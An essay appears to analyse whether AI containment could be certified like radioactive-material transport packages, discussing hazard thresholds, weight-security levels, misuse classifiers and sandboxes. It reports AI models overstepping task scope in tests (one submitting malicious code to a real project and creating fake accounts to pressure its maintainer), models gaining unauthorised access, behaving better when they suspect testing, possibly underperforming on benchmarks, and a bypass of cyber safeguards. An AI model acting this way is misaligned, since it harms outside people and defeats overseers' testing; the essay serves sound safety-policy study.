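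The data Kaplan published illustrate the difficulty. Anthropic ran automated audits of misbehaviour on four Claude models that it had put through the later stages of training together. Lower scores are better, and Haiku 5.5, the least capable model, scored 3.19, while Fable 5.2, the most capable, scored 2.67. This suggests that the stronger model behaved better, but it also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, so part of its better score could come from recognising the audit. Kaplan acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary.

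Evaluators can allow for ordinary measurement error by adding a safety margin. The margin is harder to set when a model can recognize that it is being tested, because this tends to make the model look safer than it is, and nobody knows by how much.

### Thresholds based on probability and severity

AI regulators could work back from harm, as the IAEA did for A2. They would choose the highest acceptable probability of a given harm and then derive limits on a model's capabilities from it.

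*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends something close to this. It proposes using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds, because risk estimates are not yet reliable enough. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) also starts from a tolerable level of risk and translates it into measurable indicators for the model and its safeguards.

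Policies and laws give figures for severity, but the figures differ widely. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's benchmark for new biological and chemical weapons is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. None of the three sets a maximum probability. Anthropic instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause such harm.

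An invented example shows why a number is hard to produce. Suppose a regulator allows a model to cause at most 0.0001 mass-casualty attacks a year on average. The developer estimates that 20 groups a year would attempt an attack, that the model would make the decisive difference for one in 100 of them, and that one in 50 of those would succeed. The expected number is 20 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.004 attacks a year, which is 40 times the limit. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 25 times below the limit to 40,000 times above it.

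Supporters of such estimates could reply that nuclear regulators also started with little data, and that A2 still depends on the poorly supported assumption that a bystander inhales a millionth of the contents.

A2 is a limited precedent for AI hazard estimates. If a person's true intake were five millionths of a package's contents instead of the assumed one millionth, every inhalation limit would be five times too high, but the comparison between plutonium and americium would still hold. Each AI threat needs its own guesses about attackers and obstacles, so the errors would differ between threats, and the estimates could even rank two models in the wrong order.

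There is also disagreement about whether to count all of a model's risk or only the risk it adds. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all AI developers together, so the world could become less safe if one company paused while less careful rivals continued. Its policy therefore lets it justify going ahead partly on marginal risk, the risk its own models add to what others already pose. Marginal risk may be relevant to a decision about release, but it would be a poor basis for a hazard measure. The A2 of cobalt-60 does not depend on how much cobalt others ship, whereas a model's marginal risk rating would fall whenever a competitor released something equally dangerous. Anthropic partly recognises this problem, since its policy also requires it to report the absolute risk.

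Rough estimates may still be worth publishing, because outsiders can then challenge each assumption separately. But the estimates are not precise enough to decide whether a particular model may enter a particular containment system.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision and the default limits

AI companies have come closer to the A2 system in how they treat unknowns. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft, although it had not yet established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these protections.

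Anthropic's policy at the time called for the higher level of protection, ASL-3, if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. Anthropic had determined this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not do so for Opus 4. It ruled out the need for protections beyond ASL-3. It also wanted to develop and test the new protections before they became essential, and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

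The default limits for unidentified radioactive material follow similar reasoning, and in both cases the burden of caution gives people a reason to find out more.

But the IAEA's defaults are better justified, because they are safe unless the material contains something outside a list of more than 1,200 radionuclides. There is no such list of the abilities a new model might have. Anthropic moved Opus 4 up one level, to ASL-3, and relied on its own tests to rule out more dangerous abilities. If those tests had missed one, ASL-3 might not have been enough.

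OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Assuming the worst helps only if the developer has safeguards strong enough for that case. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 framework had not specified what Critical capability would require. A developer also cannot divide a model into smaller loads, as a consignor with too much unidentified powder can.

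The AI defaults are also voluntary. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case for safety at each threshold, but says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone. The IAEA's default limits, by contrast, are mandatory for consignors in countries that have adopted its rules.

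### Which of the five properties AI has

The table compares the three main candidates with A2. Pretraining loss has much the same strengths and weaknesses as compute, except that developers learn it later.

| What A2 provides | Training compute | Capability thresholds | Probability and severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harm endpoint | No | In part; each threshold names a kind of harm | Possible, but nobody has agreed on one |
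| Value known in advance | Yes, to the developer | Only after training | Only after training, and very roughly |
| Rule for mixtures | Only within one model | No | In principle, if the risks are independent |
| Predictable change | No | No | No |
| Cautious default | In part, through the EU's presumption | In part, through company policies | No |

AI therefore has partial versions of three of the properties: a harm endpoint, a value known in advance and a cautious default. No single measure has all three. Compute is known early but is a weak indicator of harm, while whether a model crosses a capability threshold is a better indicator but is known only later. AI also has no usable rule for mixtures and no way to predict how a model's abilities will change after classification.

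Capability thresholds are more like the toxicity groups that the IAEA used from 1961 to 1973 than like A2, because they rank hazards only roughly and without a common unit. A containment scheme could likewise start with a few broad classes of model and put any model whose class is uncertain in the higher one.

The lack of predictable change is harder to work around. A radionuclide placed in the right group in 1961 was just as dangerous per becquerel in 1973, while a model may become more dangerous within months if someone gives it better tools. An AI classification would have to state which tools and fine-tuning it covered and expire after a set period, even if nobody had changed the weights.

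## Whether AI containment could be tested and certified before the model is chosen

A developer could build and test a containment system first and choose the models for it later, but only if the test results still held with a real model inside. Whether they would depends on what the system is for. AI developers have three containment jobs:

- stopping outsiders from copying a model's weights;
- limiting what users can obtain from the model, such as instructions for making a weapon;
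- limiting what the model itself can reach, such as the internet or the developer's other computers.

A safeguard that does one of these jobs may be useless for the others. Encrypting the weights does not stop a customer from asking the model for help with a cyberattack, and a thief can run a stolen copy without the filter that screens customers' requests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on weight security and on sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off computing environment).

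### Stopping the theft of weights

Weight security is the easiest of these jobs to test without the model. The weights are stored as a large file of numbers, and a file of random numbers of the same size is about as hard to steal. Testers could hire a team to try to steal the random file, as package testers use dummy contents in place of spent fuel.

The real model still matters in one way, because a more capable model attracts better-funded thieves. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues dealt with this in a 2024 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, by grading security according to the attacker it should resist:

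| Security level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

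The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that there are 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. The RAND team estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker and recommended preliminary benchmarks for the report's five security levels.

None of the definitions refers to the model's capabilities, so an inspector could in principle assess a data centre before it held a model. For SL3, ten experienced professionals could spend several months trying to steal the dummy file. For SL5, nobody will spend $1 billion on a practice theft, so the evidence would have to come from reviewing the design and testing its parts. Package designers similarly rely on calculation when a full-scale test is impractical.

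Some company frameworks pair these levels with capability thresholds. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could significantly help with biological or chemical weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The company evaluates the model first and then matches the security to it. This order works badly at the highest level because the buildings and chips take years to design, so the model may be ready first.

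### Building for SL5 in advance

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted preliminary requirements for the highest level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical working groups include security engineers from leading AI companies. The task force wants these companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore starts with the measures that take longest, such as building secure facilities and getting chip makers to add security features.

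Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. The enclaves would run only software that the company had tested and signed. Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave, so that a thief who got past every other defence would still need a long time to copy the weights:

Time to copy = size of the weights ÷ maximum outbound rate

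Suppose the hardware limits outgoing data to 20 kilobytes a second. Copying a 2-terabyte model would take 100 million seconds, or just over three years, while copying a 100-gigabyte model would take 58 days. The same limit therefore protects the larger model well but the smaller one poorly, and the draft tells companies to set it according to the size of their models.

An authority could still approve the enclave before anyone chose a model. The certificate would give the outbound rate and allow any model whose smallest usable copy was above a certain size. This would be a contents limit like A2, but a minimum instead of a maximum.

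The limit also restricts how the enclave can be used. Twenty kilobytes a second is roughly 3,000 English words, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a public chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues intend it for internal use, mainly by a company that is close to automating its own AI research.

The draft is much weaker as a model for certification because each company decides which of its models need SL5, and its own chief security officer or site manager accredits the building. The transport rules allow self-declaration only for small loads and require a government certificate for large ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that private firms cannot reach SL5 alone because it requires secure sites and counterintelligence support that only governments can provide. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting of staff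 could ever be good enough.

### A precedent in cryptography

Governments already certify cryptographic modules, one component of weight security, without asking what they will protect. These modules are the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages the keys, and the US federal standard for them is FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and a programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Canada's cyber security agency reviews the results and issues the certificate.

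The standard has four levels. Level 1 sets basic requirements. A Level 2 module must show signs if someone has tampered with it, and a Level 3 module must also respond to tampering, for example by erasing its keys if someone opens the case. Level 4 adds protection against attacks such as exposing the module to extreme temperatures or voltages. The laboratory does not need to know whether the customer will encrypt payroll records or model weights, because the module processes both as ones and zeros.

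The SL5 draft builds on these certificates by requiring at least Level 3 of the current version, FIPS 140-3, for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. Each link needs two of these devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

FIPS 140 is the closest working example of certifying a container before anyone has chosen its contents, but each certificate covers only a particular version of a cryptographic module, set up in a particular way. That is much less than a whole containment system. For example, a company could encrypt its model's weights with a certified module and then email the key to the wrong person.

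Certified products can also have serious flaws. In 2017, researchers found that security chips made by Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys for years. Some of the affected products had FIPS 140 certificates, but the tests had not covered that weakness.

The contents still matter when a customer chooses a module. Thiergart and colleagues note that the US government and its contractors can use encryptors that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than Level 3. The sensitivity of the data determines which certificate is necessary but doesn't change the test, much as A2 determines whether a shipment needs a Type A or a Type B package.

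FIPS 140 certificates also expire, normally after five years, and NIST scheduled the last certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to lose their active status in September 2026. Certificates can last for years partly because the data inside a module does nothing, which is also true of stored weights but not of a running model.

### Limiting what users can obtain

Developers can change the safeguards against misuse without changing the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations working in cyber defence or biomedical research must apply to use it.

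Much of the protection comes from classifiers, small AI systems that monitor the conversation and block harmful requests or answers. When Anthropic launched the first version, Fable 5, in June 2026, blocked queries went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

An authority could test a classifier without the main model by giving it thousands of harmful and harmless requests and counting its mistakes. But the harm from a mistake depends on the model behind the classifier. Missing one dangerous request in 1,000 may be acceptable if the model gives a useless answer, but not if it gives an expert one. Type B packages have the same problem, since a leak within the limit for cobalt may exceed the limit for americium.

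Anthropic had to make this kind of judgement in September 2026, when it upgraded Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company kept the biology safeguards from Fable 5 because it judged that the new model was still below its next threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It could reuse them only because it had tested the new model. But Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks, so Anthropic gave the cyber safeguards a wider safety margin.

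Safeguards also change too quickly for a long-lived certificate. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The US government imposed export controls within days of the launch, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. They returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Government testers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

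The 99% figure applies to a technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence about the next technique. The company has also had to loosen safeguards that blocked too much. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A certificate for the launch safeguards would have been out of date in about three weeks.

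An authority could therefore write the test for user safeguards in advance, specifying the kinds of request to include and the error rates it would accept. It could not issue the approval until the developer had run the test on the model it planned to release.

### Limiting what the model can reach

Unlike radioactive contents, an AI agent (a model that can use tools and carry out long tasks) may search for a way out of its containment if that would help it finish its task.

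In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model ran without its cyber safeguards. In 9 of the 43 runs it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

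AISI had opened the connection itself, so the model did not break out of anything. The only barrier between the model and the software project was the scope of its task, which the model exceeded.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios, counting how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

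A containment system that relies on the model's good behaviour could thus look excellent with one model and fail most of the time with another. Even a score of zero is hard to interpret. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, so it might behave worse where an attack was easier. The newer Claude models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, and they might act differently elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more freely than it would in a real setting, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

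AISI aims to make the test environment safe however the model behaves. It paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while the tests run, and a review of how it designs them. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It advises organisations to give agents few permissions, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and practise emergency shutdowns.

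An inspector could check nearly all of these measures without knowing which model would run there, but whether they are strong enough depends on how capable the model is. Many companies isolate untrusted software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a security firm's finding that an ordinary virtual machine can no longer hold an agent with strong hacking skills. This changed because the models improved. By contrast, the drop that a steel cask must survive stays at 9 metres from year to year.

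Containment can be tested most reliably when the model is allowed to do very little. Inspectors can confirm that a computer has no outside connections by tracing its cables and checking for radio signals, and the result hardly depends on which model it runs. The isolation is never complete, because people still read what the model writes and may act on it. An agent that has to browse the web or send email needs some connections, so inspectors also have to test whether it can misuse them. A more capable agent is likely to find more ways to do that.

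A good design also has to be set up correctly every time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions for each test described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the cases. It then searched about 481 million and found no others as serious.

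These cases resemble the cobalt source that left Leeds without its shielding plug. A simple check could have prevented them, such as trying to reach an outside website from the test computer before loading the model.

### Proposals that come close

Several groups are working on standards that would rate the container separately from the model. In *The AI escape is a red herring*, Whiteley (2026) argues that the real problem is that there is no way to tell a good sandbox from a bad one, and discusses scoring how well sandboxes contain agents. Of these proposals, Whiteley's is the closest to a transport package test applied to what the model can reach.

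The main work on weight security is on data centres. The programme for NIST's July workshop (2026) included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework for AI data centre standards from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the same month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft study of security gaps in AI computing facilities. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, so some of this work may become official.

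FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends using a proven general standard, with additions for AI, until a dedicated AI standard exists. The SL5 draft does this by extending NIST's widely used catalogue of security controls. The approach is sensible because most of a secure data centre is not specific to AI, and inspectors already know how to check it.

The SL5 Task Force comes closest to preparing containment before the model exists. Unlike the transport system, its draft has no outside body to certify the containment and no common rule for which models it may hold.

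### An illustrative three-tier scheme

The following scheme, invented for illustration, adds those two features. Its numbers are placeholders that a real authority would have to justify.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | Approved websites only | One monitored gateway | None |
| Theft test | One professional tries for a month to steal a dummy weight file | Ten professionals try for three months, one of them with an employee's access | A government team of 100 tries for six months, and inspectors review the building, chips and staff vetting |
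| Reach test | A strong model with its safeguards off tries to reach planted targets | As Tier 1, with human experts helping the model | As Tier 2, with a search for hidden connections |
| To pass | No usable copy gets out, and the model reaches no target | As Tier 1, and staff notice every attack within a day | As Tier 2, and copying the weights would take at least three years |
| Certifier | The developer, which keeps the evidence | An accredited laboratory | A government authority |
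| Permitted models | Those shown to be below every capability threshold | Those that have reached a first threshold, or might have | Those that fit a description on the certificate |
| Expiry of theft test | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Expiry of reach test | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |

In every tier, any model a developer loaded would also have to be no better at hacking than the model used in the reach test. To apply this rule, the authority would need only a way to tell which of two models was the better hacker, not a unit of hazard. Benchmarks can often show this, although a model that deliberately performed badly on them could be wrongly approved.

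The planted targets would sit on a closed network that only looked like the outside world, so a model that broke out would do no damage. A single failed attempt to reach them would prove little. If a model tries 300 times and never succeeds, testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 1%, provided the attempts are independent. For the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row. These figures apply only to attempts like the ones in the test.

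The result of the reach test goes out of date sooner because the models improve so fast. METR estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months, which implies roughly a threefold increase in six months and a tenfold increase in a year. Although time horizon does not measure hacking skill, a five-year certificate, like those issued under FIPS 140, would be worthless long before it expired.

The scheme does not certify user safeguards. A developer would still have to test those on each model before releasing it.

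Suppose a company has its data centre certified to Tier 2 in January, while its next model is still in training. In March its evaluators cannot rule out that the model has reached the first threshold for biological weapons, and they find it slightly worse at hacking than the model used in the reach test. The company can move it into the data centre without a new inspection. In May the company finishes a model that is better at hacking than the one used in the test. It may not load this model until the data centre has passed the reach test against a model at least as good at hacking. The company does not have to repeat the whole certification, because the theft test remains valid.

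The evaluators have to run the new model somewhere before they can classify it. The IAEA's default limits suggest a cautious approach of training and testing every frontier model in Tier 3, then moving it down once the results are in. That would be expensive, because a company would need enough Tier 3 computing power for its largest training runs. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that their rules would let companies spread such training across several sites.

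The weakest part of the scheme is how it defines the permitted models, because the definition depends on capability thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's latest model falls short of the second threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but complains that nobody knows what test result would have crossed it. A certificate that allowed models "below the threshold" would be just as vague.

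### Attackers who adapt

The 9-metre drop test has stayed useful for decades because accidents don't change in response to it. If an authority published a fixed list of attacks for testing AI containment, developers would defend against those attacks, but hackers could study the list and try something else.

RAND's levels suggest a way around this, because they fix the attacker's resources but not the attack, so testers have to search for the worst one. The IAEA's drop test similarly fixes the height but requires the package to land at the most damaging angle, which testers have to find.

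The results are less repeatable than those of a drop test, because two laboratories that drop the same package should get the same damage, while two teams of ten hackers may find quite different flaws. An authority could check how good a team is by secretly planting flaws for it to find. Suppose it plants 20 and the team finds 16 of them, or 80%, along with 8 real flaws that nobody knew about. If the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones, there were about 10 real flaws in all (8 ÷ 0.8), so about two remain.

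This is probably too optimistic, because the undiscovered flaws are likely to be the ones that are hard to find. But it would let the authority roughly compare laboratories. The short expiry dates would also help, because each retest would use newer methods of attack.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A damaged Type B package usually releases a small part of its contents, and the harm grows with the amount released. The harm from stolen model weights is closer to all or nothing. Part of a model is probably useless, but a complete copy has all of the model's abilities, and the thief can make as many more copies as there are computers to run them. Emergency teams cannot remove those copies the way they would clean up spilled radioactive material.

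The outbound limit partly answers this objection, because a thief could only copy the weights slowly. If copying a model takes just over three years and staff discover the theft after a month, the thief has less than 3% of the weights. Passing the test would then depend on detecting attacks as well as withstanding them, so the illustrative scheme requires staff to notice attacks.

Tier 1 can be justified in the same way as Type A packages. A serious attack could succeed, but the theft of a permitted model would do tolerable harm. This argument holds only if the evaluators have accounted for the tools and further training a thief might add.

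A rival can also catch up without copying any weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) looks at the theft of the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. It identifies 44 ways to attack them and proposes five security levels to match those for weights. But these insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can pass some of them on. A certified vault for weights would slow down a thief who wanted to use a model straight away, but it would do much less against a well-funded competitor that wanted to build its own.

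### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. No containment standard can apply after that, because the developer no longer controls where the model runs. *Security*, a talk on data centre security published by the research organisation FAR.AI, leaves such models out and calls them "a whole other situation".

A certification scheme could also cover the decision to publish a model. The transport rules exempt material that is too weakly radioactive to need a package, and an AI authority could similarly allow open release only for models below a low hazard limit. The limit would need a wide safety margin, because users will keep improving a published model and nobody can withdraw it. The authority would also need legal power over developers who never apply for a certificate, including those in other countries.

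Open models also weaken the case for guarding closed ones against theft, since preventing a theft achieves little if anyone can download an equally dangerous model. Limits on what a model can reach still matter. AISI would have needed to keep Mythos 5 away from a stranger's software project even if similar models had been free to download.

### No agreed accident

Package designers know roughly which accidents to prepare for, such as a crash, a fire or a sinking. AI developers disagree about whether the main danger is a foreign intelligence service, a careless customer or the model itself. Without agreement on the main danger, any containment test might seem arbitrary.

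The IAEA had a similar problem with its "maximum credible accident" and replaced it with fixed tests based partly on judgement. AI standards can start the same way. The 1,000 people and $1 billion in the definition of SL5 are round numbers, but two companies that use them can design against the same attacker.

Checking such a choice afterwards is harder. The accident studies that support the IAEA's tests have stayed relevant because lorries and trains have not become many times faster. AI incidents are now frequent enough to learn from. In 2026 alone, AISI and Anthropic reported models reaching real systems through a connection opened on purpose and through one left open by mistake. An authority could add both cases to its reach test immediately. It would then have to revise the test as new incidents came in, probably several times a year, whereas the IAEA has made only a few major additions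 to its Type B tests since the 1980s.
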